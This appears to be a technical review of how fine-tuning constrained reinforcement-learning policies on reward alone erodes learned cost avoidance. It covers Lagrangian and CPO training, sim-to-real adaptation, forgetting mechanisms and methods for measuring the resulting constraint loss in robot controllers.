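# Loss of Learned Constraint Satisfaction When Policies Are Fine-Tuned for Reward

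## Constrained policies and adaptation to changed dynamics

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, making actions that earn a high numerical reward more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which counts events that should seldom happen, such as collisions or excess speed. The controller learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a limit. When physical conditions later change, engineers often train the controller further to recover its performance, but this can weaken or remove the cost-avoiding behavior.

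Suppose a robot arm has learned in simulation to reach targets quickly without running its joints into their limits. The real arm's joints have different friction, so a motion that stopped in time in the simulator may now stop too late, and engineers continue training on the hardware. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a KUKA arm, varying joint stiffness and damping but not friction. The arm moved two joints toward one of four targets at up to 20 degrees per second. Every tenth of a second, it lost reward equal to its distance from the target. If either joint reached a preset rotation limit, the arm incurred a cost and the episode (one attempt at the task, lasting at most ten seconds) ended.

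In simulation, the arm's controller learned to keep its average cost within the limit. The team then trained it further on one target at a time, with 100 attempts per target. When this training optimized only reward, reward improved slightly, but the arm sped up, overshot its targets and ran into the joint limits, and it did not recover. When the training also took cost into account, the arm slowed down near the target or kept away from it, and average cost stayed within the limit.

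The unchanged controller already hit the limits for some targets when it first ran under the new conditions, so further training did not cause all of the violations. The scoring rule may also have made the damage worse than it would be elsewhere, because hitting a limit ended the episode and therefore the distance penalty. A cost for hitting a limit, equal to the current distance times the remaining time, had canceled that advantage, but reward-only fine-tuning (further training with no cost term in its objective) removed that cost.

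### The constrained problem

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In the arm's case it is a small neural network that takes in the joint positions and the offset from the target and puts out joint velocities. The dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that state $s'$ follows when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Friction, a worn gear and a missing leg all enter the problem through $P$. Reward $R$ and cost $C$ each attach a number to every such step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. Summing over an episode and averaging over many gives two totals:

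$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

The budget $d$ is the most expected cost allowed. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) states the problem in this form and allows several costs, each with its own limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) calls the CMDP the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning and notes that a person has to choose the threshold. In Safety Gym, the paper's set of simulated robots that move among hazards, the cost is by default 1 at each timestep with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.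 Costs are not discounted, so $J_C$ is the expected number of unsafe timesteps in an episode, and a budget of 25 allows an average of 25 per episode.

Both expectations are over trajectories, which depend on both the policy and the dynamics $P$. A policy with unchanged weights can therefore stay within its budget under one $P$ and exceed it under another.

Instead of using a constraint, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. Ray and colleagues object that designers cannot determine the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behavior, and too large a penalty may prevent the agent from learning the task at all. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on unsafe events, and the algorithm has to find the penalty that enforces it.

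### How training enforces the budget

The most common way to find it is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_{\pi} \, \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \, \big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ works as a price: it states how much reward one unit of cost is worth. At $\lambda = 2$, a detour that avoids one collision pays off if it gives up less than 2 units of reward. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price by the rule

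$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda + \eta \, (\hat{J}_C - d)\big),$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ a step size. Suppose the budget is 25 and $\eta$ is 0.01. A measured cost of 40 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15, and a measured cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05, unless it is already at zero.

The Lagrange multiplier that weights the penalty rises in response to violations, so it tends to act late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed cost and multiplier oscillating throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. They traced this to the update rule, which adds up past gaps between cost and its limit. Using a method from control engineering, they made the multiplier also respond to the current gap and its trend. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same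 weakness for a fixed policy, where the penalty stays at zero while average cost is within the limit and takes effect only after a violation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still attribute oscillation and frequent violations to both the classical rule and Stooke and colleagues' version. They report up to 74% fewer violations with their own controller. This lag matters more during adaptation on hardware than in a simulator, because the machine physically carries out every intermediate policy.

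The policy network does not include $\lambda$, $d$, or the cost critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost critic as a second estimator, alongside the one for reward, that predicts future cost and helps guide the updates. Deployment needs only the mapping from states to actions, which met the budget under the old dynamics. If someone resumes training on reward alone, cost has zero weight from the first update.

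Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the simpler of two algorithms that recur in experiments on this subject. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. To prevent destructive jumps, it clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving further in the favored direction doesn't increase the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, clipping at those values averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no restriction.

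PPO's clip restrains each update only relative to the previous policy, so many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started. PPO's objective has no cost term. The constrained variant, PPO-Lagrangian, adds a Lagrange multiplier, which it adjusts by comparing the average cost per episode with the budget (*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, 2026).

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, puts the budget into every update. At each step it looks for the largest estimated gain in reward among policies that satisfy two conditions: their estimated cost is within $d$, and their action probabilities stay close to those of the current policy. Closeness here means an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, of at most $\delta$. The estimates use states that the current policy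 visits, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones, so the guarantee is approximate:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking the new policy's actions instead of the old policy's. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is 1,400 times $\epsilon$, which is a very loose worst-case bound.

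Ray and colleagues compared these algorithms across the 18 Safety Gym environments that contain hazards, with three random seeds in each. With plain PPO's results set to 1, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.24 and a constraint violation of 0.026. CPO had a return of 0.78 and a violation of 0.59, which surprised them given its guarantee. In these tasks, staying close to the constraint limit meant giving up about three quarters of the reward, which later fine-tuning on reward alone could regain.

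### Why adaptation happens, and why it may see only reward

The most familiar reason to train a deployed policy further is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator's dynamics and those of the real machine. One response is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulator's parameters widely during training so that the real values fall inside the range. Josifovski and colleagues sampled joint stiffness and damping between 10 and 1,000. When they later matched the simulator to the real arm's torques, they settled on 10 and 20, at the bottom of that range. A policy trained across the whole range can be robust but still inefficient on the one arm it controls.

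The machine also changes. Josifovski and colleagues mention wear and daily and seasonal swings in temperature. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover whose parts degrade on terrain that no simulator reproduced. The paper's simulated tests are harsher. In them, a running robot loses a leg, gets it back and later loses another, while the speed limit stays the same.

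Adaptation can leave out the constraint cost because data on hardware are scarce. The KUKA arm had 12,800 simulated episodes for training, then 100 for each target during adaptation. If an unsafe event occurs on average once in 200 episodes, a run of 100 will contain none about 60% of the time, and a cost that never appears cannot influence the updates. The cost can also be hard to measure. In one of Coursey and colleagues' tasks, a simulated arm must work around a coffee mug, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. A simulator provides that number directly, but a robot in a real kitchen would need a camera and software to estimate it.

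The cost can also be left out without anyone deciding to remove it. At every step, Safety Gym returns the reward as a standard output and puts the cost in a side channel for additional information. An off-the-shelf PPO program that reads only the standard outputs will run without an error message and never use the cost. Josifovski and colleagues' method keeps the cost during adaptation, but they write the goal in simulation as maximizing reward subject to constraints and the goal on the real system as maximizing reward alone.

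### Forgetting, and what kind of constraint is at stake

Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behavior when a network trains on something new. The new training changes weights on which the old behavior depended, and nothing in the new data corrects the damage. Researchers in continual learning, which studies training over a sequence of changing tasks, have mostly examined this as a loss of task performance. Coursey and colleagues' formal definition of safe continual learning also includes cost. After learning under new conditions, a policy should keep its reward under every earlier condition within a tolerance of its previous level, and keep its cost within budget under both the earlier and present conditions. However, their forgetting score measures only reward or task success, and they report total cost during training separately. A policy could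 therefore get a perfect forgetting score while exceeding its cost budget under earlier conditions.

Coursey and colleagues (2026) posed as an open question whether behavior that a policy learned under a constraint survives later training for reward. The policy could lose that behavior through forgetting or because the reward favors breaking the limit. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy that keeps its task performance does not necessarily stay safe, and they recommend testing an updated policy under both the old and the current conditions. The old conditions still matter for the rover because it may drive back onto terrain it has crossed before.

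The answer also depends on how strict the constraint is. The constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ is soft, meaning that it only has to hold on average. If the budget is 25 unsafe timesteps per episode, a policy with no unsafe timesteps in 99 episodes and 2,500 in the hundredth meets it exactly. Zhou and colleagues add that a limit on expected cost is only as meaningful as the cost itself, which may not capture the physical hazard. Stricter formulations within the CMDP framework include limits on the probability of a high-cost episode, on the average cost of the worst episodes, and on the expected cost in each state separately.

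A hard constraint must never be broken. Coursey and colleagues give rocket engine control as an example, and note that an agent under such a constraint must not forget any safety-critical behavior. Most of the evidence on adaptation, including theirs and that of Josifovski and colleagues, concerns soft constraints. An engineer with a hard limit can still learn from it which methods fail, since a policy that exceeds its budget on average must have broken the limit in some episode. Success in these experiments is much weaker evidence that a method will respect a hard limit, because a policy with a low average cost may still break the limit once.

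## Measuring whether adaptation weakened the constraint

When an adapted policy exceeds its budget, the cause may be the new dynamics, the fine-tuning or both. Separating the two takes four measurements. An engineer runs the prior policy (the constrained policy as it stood before adaptation) and the adapted policy under both the old and the new dynamics, and records the average cost each time. Three differences between these costs then answer three questions:

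$$\text{transfer gap} = J_C^{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{prior}}) - J_C^{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{prior}})$$

$$\text{adaptation effect} = J_C^{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{adapted}}) - J_C^{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{prior}})$$

$$\text{retention loss} = J_C^{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{adapted}}) - J_C^{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{prior}})$$

The transfer gap is the rise in cost caused by the new dynamics alone. The adaptation effect is the change in cost from fine-tuning under the new conditions, and the retention loss is the change in cost from fine-tuning under the conditions where the policy first learned the constraint. Erosion means a positive adaptation effect or a positive retention loss in a policy that had learned to meet the constraint.

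### A worked example

Suppose the budget is 25 and the four measurements come out as follows.

| | Old dynamics | New dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 20 | 32 |
| Adapted policy | 38 | 45 |

The transfer gap is 12, so the prior policy was already 7 over budget before fine-tuning. The adaptation effect is 13 and the retention loss is 18. Someone who had only the first and last measurements, 20 and 45, would see a rise of 25 and might attribute all of it to fine-tuning, which caused about half.

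The transfer gap and the adaptation effect always add up to that total rise. The retention loss is not part of the sum, and the other two quantities don't determine it. In the example, the retention loss is larger than the adaptation effect because the change in dynamics adds 12 to the prior policy's cost but only 7 to the adapted policy's.

If the 45 were 24 instead, the adaptation effect would be −8, and the adapted policy would meet the constraint under the new dynamics, so it would pass a test under present conditions. Under the old dynamics, its cost would still be 38, which is 13 over budget, and the retention loss would still be 18. This violation under the old dynamics matters for a robot whose damaged leg may be repaired, but much less if the old dynamics came from a rough simulation and the real machine will never behave that way.

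Fine-tuning can also raise a policy's cost without causing a violation. If it had raised the cost under the old dynamics from 20 to 24, the retention loss would have been 4, but the policy would still have been within budget. A report on an adapted policy therefore needs to include the four costs as well as the three differences.

### Running the four evaluations

The comparison requires a copy of the prior policy saved before adaptation starts, including any running averages the software uses to scale the policy's inputs. The saved policy's constraint cost under the new dynamics is best measured both before and after the adaptation period, because a physical machine keeps wearing during training. With only the earlier measurement, any change in constraint cost caused by wear would be counted as an effect of adaptation.

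During training a policy samples its actions at random, partly to explore. For evaluation, the engineer turns this off and has the policy take its mean or most probable action, as it usually would in deployment. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy this way for 100 episodes. One of their runs, with a simulated four-legged robot, illustrates why training logs are a poor substitute. The log showed a return of 2,715 about two thirds of the way through training, but the final policy, tested without exploration, had a return of −628. Some of that drop may have come from the last third of training. (If the deployed controller will sample its actions, the test should sample them too.)

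Both policies should also face the same random events. A simulator draws its starting positions and obstacle layouts from a seed, so running the two policies on the same list of seeds gives one cost difference per seed. The variance of the average difference over $n$ seeds is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two policies' costs and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Suppose both standard deviations are 15 and there are 100 episodes. With separate seeds, the 95% margin of error is about 4.2. With matched seeds and a correlation of 0.8 it is about 1.9, enough to detect a retention loss of 3 that the unmatched test would miss.

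*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) gives a case where matching seeds changed the conclusion. In a simulated economy, adding a basic income to the government's policy changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% interval over 22 matched seeds was −0.052 to −0.027, but treating the same runs as independent widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Matching doesn't help if the paired results are uncorrelated, and it makes the estimate less precise if they are negatively correlated. Hardware has no seed to match, but an engineer can test both policies with the same starting positions and targets, alternating between the two.

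The number of training runs needed depends on what is being judged. For one adapted policy about to go into service, more episodes of that policy are enough. A claim about a fine-tuning method needs several adaptation runs, because the same method can produce quite different policies. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the 95% margin of error on final scores shrank as they added training runs in *CRAX*, a set of fast simulated safety tasks. The margin was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. In the example, a 22% margin would be 10 on the cost of 45 and 7 on the cost of 32. If the runs were independent, the adaptation effect of 13 would have a margin of about 12, barely enough to rule out zero. Close agreement among a few runs is weak reassurance, because on two *CRAX* tasks three runs happened to agree and gave a narrower interval than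 20 runs did.

Even a narrow interval describes only the average, and for a safety constraint the behavior of each policy usually matters. In such cases, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting individual runs or reporting tolerance intervals, which cover a stated share of the policies a method produces.

### What can be mistaken for erosion, or hide it

A jump in cost right after the dynamics change is easily taken for forgetting. Cost in the first episodes, before any update, can only come from the change in conditions (or from exploration, if it is still on). As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, observed a transfer gap with no fine-tuning involved at all. They trained policies in randomized simulations and ran them unchanged on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. The policies met the cost budget in simulation and far exceeded it on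 both machines. The paper also proves a bound on the real cost:

$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_C^{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D].$$

Here $D$ measures how far the simulator's prediction of the next state is from what really happens, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. $L$ is how sharply expected future cost can change between neighboring states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is $99L$, so a small error at each step allows a large transfer gap.

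In Coursey and colleagues' coffee-mug test, the arm closed a faucet, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated all three tasks. With CPO, cost jumped when the arm first moved from the faucet to the button, and again when it returned to the button in the second round. They concluded that CPO had catastrophically forgotten the constraint. The first jump doesn't establish this, since the policy had never trained on the button task and may have carried its old motions into a new setting. Forgetting is a better explanation for the second jump. To confirm it, one would save the policy at the end of the first round of button training and compare its cost on that task with the cost of the policy that returned to it later.

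Low cost can be just as misleading, because a policy that performs badly may be unable to break the limit. A robot that can barely run won't exceed a speed limit. In Coursey and colleagues' tests with a damaged running robot, a method that replayed old experience had about a tenth of plain PPO's cost but only a quarter of its reward. In a navigation task with a cost budget of 25, Tetteh and Fleming found that CPO had a mean cost of 19 but a return of only 2.9, while three other algorithms had returns of about 25. Each of the four costs should therefore appear beside the reward.

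The same problem can produce a false alarm. Suppose a robot loses a leg and the prior policy can only drag it along, at a cost of 0. Fine-tuning gets it running again at a cost of 15, well within budget. The adaptation effect is 15, which counts as erosion under the definition above, yet fine-tuning may have only restored the robot's ability to go too fast, without weakening the learned constraint. The retention loss is more informative here, because the prior policy could run properly under the old dynamics.

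The policy must also have learned some constraint behavior before adaptation. In Coursey and colleagues' comparison, neither plain PPO nor PPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier behavior, was trained on cost. Their high costs show what training on reward produces in those tasks, but are not evidence that a constrained policy lost anything.

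Even a prior policy trained on cost may have learned nothing from it. On two of the easiest tasks in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, PPO with no cost term still ended within the budget. Before measuring whether adaptation weakened the constraint, it is sensible to train a policy on reward alone under the old dynamics. If that policy's cost is also below 25, the prior policy's cost of 20 is no evidence that it learned avoidance.

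Finally, a mean cost within the budget can hide rare but severe events. Tetteh and Fleming also average the cost over each policy's worst tenth of episodes, and they call the policy tail-safe if that figure is within the budget. None of the five standard algorithms they tested on navigation tasks was tail-safe. CPO's cost averaged 19 over all episodes but 139 over the worst tenth.

Adaptation could raise the cost of the worst episodes without changing the mean cost. If the prior policy has a cost of 20 in every episode, and the adapted policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 200 in ten, the mean retention loss is zero, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes rises from 20 to 200. All three differences can be computed for the worst tenth as well as for the mean. With 100 episodes, each worst-tenth average uses only ten of them, so measuring the worst tenth needs a larger test.

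### Testing states the policy no longer visits

All of these measurements come from running a policy, so they cover only the states it reaches. Suppose the old policy walked a robot along a ledge and had learned not to step off. Fine-tuning moves the route to the other side of the room and overwrites what the policy would do at the ledge. Its constraint cost under the old dynamics is still zero. The loss would show up only if something pushed the robot back to the ledge or an episode started there.

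A different test goes through every state in which a dangerous action is available. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, call a state safety-critical if at least one action there could lead directly to an unsafe state. They list all such states, look up the policy's most probable action in each, and report the fraction in which that action is safe:

$$\frac{\text{safety-critical states where the policy picks a safe action}}{\text{all safety-critical states}}.$$

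Checking a policy's actions in critical states reveals constraint loss that full episodes can miss, because the check doesn't depend on the route the policy takes. In one grid world, policies fine-tuned without a constraint completed every episode of the original task safely, but on average chose a safe action in only 93% of that task's critical states.

Neither test replaces the other. The fraction gives a ledge that the robot will never approach the same weight as one it passes every minute, so it can't be converted into an expected cost. It also accounts for only the next step, while a fast-moving robot may become unable to avoid an unsafe state several steps before reaching it. Finally, calculating the fraction requires a finite list of states and a rule for which actions are unsafe, which are available in a grid world but not for a robot arm with continuous joint angles.

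When a complete list can't be made, *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) proposes using a model of the environment to rank states by how much the decision there affects the outcome, then testing the policy in the highest-ranked states. When a decision is found to be unsafe, the states leading up to it move up the ranking, so the tests work backward from the hazard. The method samples decisions within groups of states, so it can miss some unsafe decisions. If a simulator is available, a simpler option is to start episodes just before known hazards, including hazards on routes that only the prior policy took.

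Anisimov and colleagues point out that a runtime shield, a filter that replaces unsafe actions before the machine carries them out, may mask forgetting. Any of these tests can also miss a loss if a shield is active. In simulation, testers can switch the shield off. On hardware, they can get similar information by counting how often it replaces actions from the prior policy and from the adapted one.

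### Control runs that separate the causes

The three differences show whether fine-tuning raised the cost, but not why. The cost may have risen because the objective no longer included it, because the policy drifted from its earlier behavior, or both. Five runs that start from the same prior policy can distinguish these explanations.

| Run | Cost in the objective | Penalty toward the prior policy | What to compare |
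|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen prior policy | No training | No training | Its cost under old and new dynamics gives the transfer gap |
| Reward only | No | No | Against the frozen policy: the effect of reward-only fine-tuning |
| Reward with cost | Yes | No | Against reward only: the effect of keeping the cost signal |
| Reward only, with penalty | No | Yes | Against reward only: what staying close to the prior policy preserves |
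| Reward with cost, with penalty | Yes | Yes | Against reward with cost: what the penalty adds once cost is present |

Josifovski and colleagues used this set for their robot arm but tested the policies only on the new system, so the retention loss is unknown.

The four training runs should use the same amount of data and the same seeds, and each needs testing under both the old and new dynamics. Suppose reward-only fine-tuning gives the costs in the example, 45 under the new dynamics and 38 under the old, while training on reward with cost gives 24 and 38. The missing cost signal then explains the violations under the new dynamics. The loss of constraint satisfaction under the old dynamics looks like forgetting, because it occurred even with the cost signal present. If adding the penalty brings the 38 back down toward 20, that supports forgetting as the explanation.

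A penalty toward the prior policy can't be expected to remove the transfer gap. In the example, a policy that kept its earlier behavior exactly would still have a constraint cost of 32 under the new dynamics, so a reward-only run with the penalty could show no erosion and still be over budget. A strong enough penalty also prevents any change, including improvements. If the penalized run has a low retention loss but earns no more reward than the frozen policy, it has preserved the constraint by not adapting.

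## How fine-tuning on reward undoes cost avoidance

Fine-tuning can raise a policy's cost for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. If the training objective no longer includes cost, the updates favor any shortcut that earns more reward, including those the constraint had suppressed. Even if the objective does include cost, learning in states the policy visits often can change what it does in hazardous states it seldom visits, because a neural network uses the same weights in every state. Finally, a cost term depends on an estimate of future cost, which was shaped by experience under the old dynamics and may be wrong under the new ones.

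### When the objective no longer includes cost

Suppose, for example, that a robot in a hazardous state can take a shortcut or go the long way round. The shortcut earns 2 more units of reward and incurs 1 more unit of cost. During constrained training the Lagrange multiplier was 3, so the shortcut's net advantage was 2 − 3 × 1 = −1. Training therefore reduced the policy's probability of taking the shortcut to 5%.

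Reward-only fine-tuning removes the multiplier, and the net advantage becomes +2. Let $p$ be the probability of taking the shortcut and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, which the network adjusts directly. The expected reward from this choice is $2p$ plus a constant, so the gradient is

$$\frac{d(2p)}{dz} = 2p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.05$ this is 0.095. Each update adds the gradient times the step size to $z$. If $t$ is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, then for small steps

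$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad t = (z + \sinh z) - (z_0 + \sinh z_0),$$

where $z_0 = -2.94$ is the log-odds of 5%. The probability reaches one half when $z = 0$, which gives $t \approx 12.4$. With a step size of 0.01, that is about 1,240 updates.

| Probability of the shortcut | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size × steps | 0 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 24.8 |

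The change is slow at first and then speeds up. Going from 5% to 10% takes nearly half of the time needed to reach 50%, and at 50% the probability is rising 28 times as fast as at the start. The start is slow because the policy generates its own training data, and a policy that rarely takes the shortcut rarely receives the extra reward. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives a curve of the same shape for policies with two actions and contrasts it with supervised learning, where the training examples don't depend on what the policy does. The gradient in supervised learning is proportional to $1-p$, which is largest when the policy is at its worst, so learning has no slow start.

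A short trial of reward-only fine-tuning can therefore look harmless. In the example, someone who stopped after 5 units would find that the policy takes the shortcut with probability 9%, and might conclude that the constraint had held. Stronger initial avoidance prolongs the slow phase but doesn't prevent the loss. The probability of taking the shortcut reaches one half after 54 units if it starts at 1%, and after about 506 units if it starts at 0.1%.

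The time also depends on the shortcut's reward advantage. With an advantage of 0.2 instead of 2, it would be ten times as long, and with no advantage the reward gradient would not change $p$. Removing the cost term should therefore increase violations most for constraints that conflict with the task, such as a speed limit on a robot that earns reward for running. The KUKA arm's faster motion and overshooting under reward-only training fit this pattern.

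In real training, unlike in the example, the gradients are noisy and the optimizer may rescale them. PPO's clip slows the climb, but a probability that rises by one fifth per batch still goes from 5% to 50% in 13 batches. A KL penalty toward the prior policy would keep the probability below 100%.

Leaving out the cost term is easy to confuse with forgetting. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one network on recorded data, first to minimize cost and then to maximize reward. It keeps a weighted cost term in the reward phase and describes this as a way to address catastrophic forgetting. In the two-action example, though, the policy would abandon the safe action even without forgetting, because the new objective ranks the shortcut higher.

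Cost can also appear in the training code without affecting the updates. Coursey and colleagues tried two ways of adding it to PPO with EWC on their damaged running robot. When they subtracted five times the cost from the reward, total cost averaged 393. When they added five times the cost to the loss function, it averaged 6,423. The results of the second method match those of the version with no cost term to every reported digit, so the loss penalty probably had no effect. A measured cost is a fixed number by the time the update runs, and adding a fixed number to a loss doesn't change its gradient. Coursey and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. An engineer can check whether a cost term affects training by doubling its weight and seeing whether the updates change.

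### When learning elsewhere changes behavior near hazards

In Schaul and colleagues' smallest example, learning in one situation can undo learning in another. A policy faces two situations, each with the same two actions but a different right one. Each situation has its own weight, but they share a bias that makes one action more likely in both. Learning the right action in one situation shifts the bias and makes the wrong action more likely in the other.

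Suppose the policy already acts correctly 95% of the time near a hazard and 50% of the time elsewhere, and trains equally often in both places. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be these two probabilities, and let $g_k = J_k(1-J_k)$, which is 0.0475 near the hazard and 0.25 elsewhere. According to Schaul and colleagues, $J_1$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2 = 0.0045 - 0.0119.$$

The first term is the improvement from training near the hazard, and the second is the damage from training elsewhere. Behavior near the hazard gets worse even though the policy trains there half the time, because the policy has nearly mastered that behavior and so gets only a small gradient from it. If training continues in both situations, the policy eventually masters both. If the policy stops visiting the hazard, the first term becomes zero, and training elsewhere continues to damage its behavior there.

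In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) described two common conditions under which pretrained policies lose skills this way. They divided a task's states into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it reaches only by getting through the close ones. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy performs well in the far states but has not learned the close ones, and it gets worse in the far states while it learns them. In an imperfect cloning gap, the pretrained policy is a slightly flawed copy of one that works throughout the task. Its small errors accumulate early in each episode, so it seldom reaches the far states, and correcting the errors damages its ability there.

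They reproduced both gaps with two states, A and B, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The policy moves from A to B with probability $\theta$, which also determines the probability of staying in B. For the state coverage gap, that probability is $2|\theta - 0.5|$. The reward is 1 for moving to B or staying there, 0 for staying in A, and −1 for leaving B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy has $\theta = 1$ and a total reward of 10. Training only in B can produce $\theta = 0$, a policy that always stays in B but never leaves A. When fine-tuning starts from A, raising $\theta$ makes the agent more likely to reach B but less likely to stay there. Training stops at $\theta = 0.11$, with a total reward of 2.22.

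The imperfect cloning gap uses different rewards and a different link between the two probabilities. The reward for staying in A is now 0.99, almost as much as for being in B. The best policy again has $\theta = 1$ and a total reward of 10, but if a small copying error lowers $\theta$ by 0.05, fine-tuning reduces it further to 0.08. Total reward is then 9.93, less than 1% below the best, but the agent waits in A for an average of 12.5 steps instead of leaving at once. If waiting in A carried a cost, the increase in cost would barely show in the reward curve.

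The losses were severe in larger experiments. In one, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained policy could do only the last two tasks. After 100,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate on the final task had fallen to zero, and it learned the whole sequence no better than a policy trained from scratch. When a penalty kept the fine-tuned policy's actions close to the pretrained policy's on stored states from the last two tasks, the fine-tuned policy completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts.

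The video game Montezuma's Revenge gave a similar result. A policy pretrained from Room 7 onward lost much of its success in that room while it learned the earlier ones. It began to improve after about 20 million steps, when it reached Room 7 again, but never regained its original success rate. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the pretrained policy copied an expert program and scored about 5,000 points. It rarely left the first level, a case of imperfect cloning. Ordinary fine-tuning made the policy worse, but adding a penalty for departing from its original actions raised the score above 10,000.

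Wołczyk and colleagues studied the loss of task skill, not cost avoidance, and the rules of each environment stayed fixed during fine-tuning. The mechanism should still carry over to constraints, because a weight update changes an action's probability in the same way whether the policy learned that action to earn reward or to avoid cost. Recovery is less likely for constraints, however. Training on reward can restore an agent's lost skill in Room 7 because the agent earns less there without it. An agent that has forgotten to avoid a hazard may instead earn more when it reaches the hazard, and if the objective omits cost, nothing in the data discourages the new behavior.

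The parallel is weaker for a constraint that applies all the time. A speed limit constrains a running robot at nearly every step, so as long as the objective includes cost, each batch of data trains the policy to obey it. A policy that has learned to avoid a ledge, however, stops producing data from the ledge.

### Why successful avoidance goes unrehearsed

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed this cycle in a simple game. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher she stands, but falls off if she goes too far. A deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the total reward that follows each action, soon learned to stop short of the edge. As training continued, falls became rare in its data, and the network drifted towards always moving uphill. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large penalty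 for falling doesn't solve the problem, because it stops having any effect once the falls drop out of the stored experience. Requests for harmful help may be similarly rare in the data used to fine-tune a language model.

The game's reward also favored the dangerous direction, so the result can't be attributed to forgetting alone. *Trial without Error* (2017) comes closer to isolating forgetting, with a test in the video game Pong. The researchers declared part of the screen off limits, although the ordinary game gave the agent no reason to avoid it. A filter blocked each attempt to enter, and the agent received a penalty larger than the best score agents achieved without supervision. After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The rules hadn't changed and the penalty still outweighed anything the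 agent could gain by entering, so the most likely explanation is interference from other learning.

The team then set the learning rate to zero. Attempts at forbidden actions fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode when the agent sampled its actions, and from 0.079 to 0 when it always took the most probable one. This is a useful diagnostic, but the policy fluctuates, so a single frozen snapshot may come from a good moment. Freezing several snapshots would give a fairer comparison.

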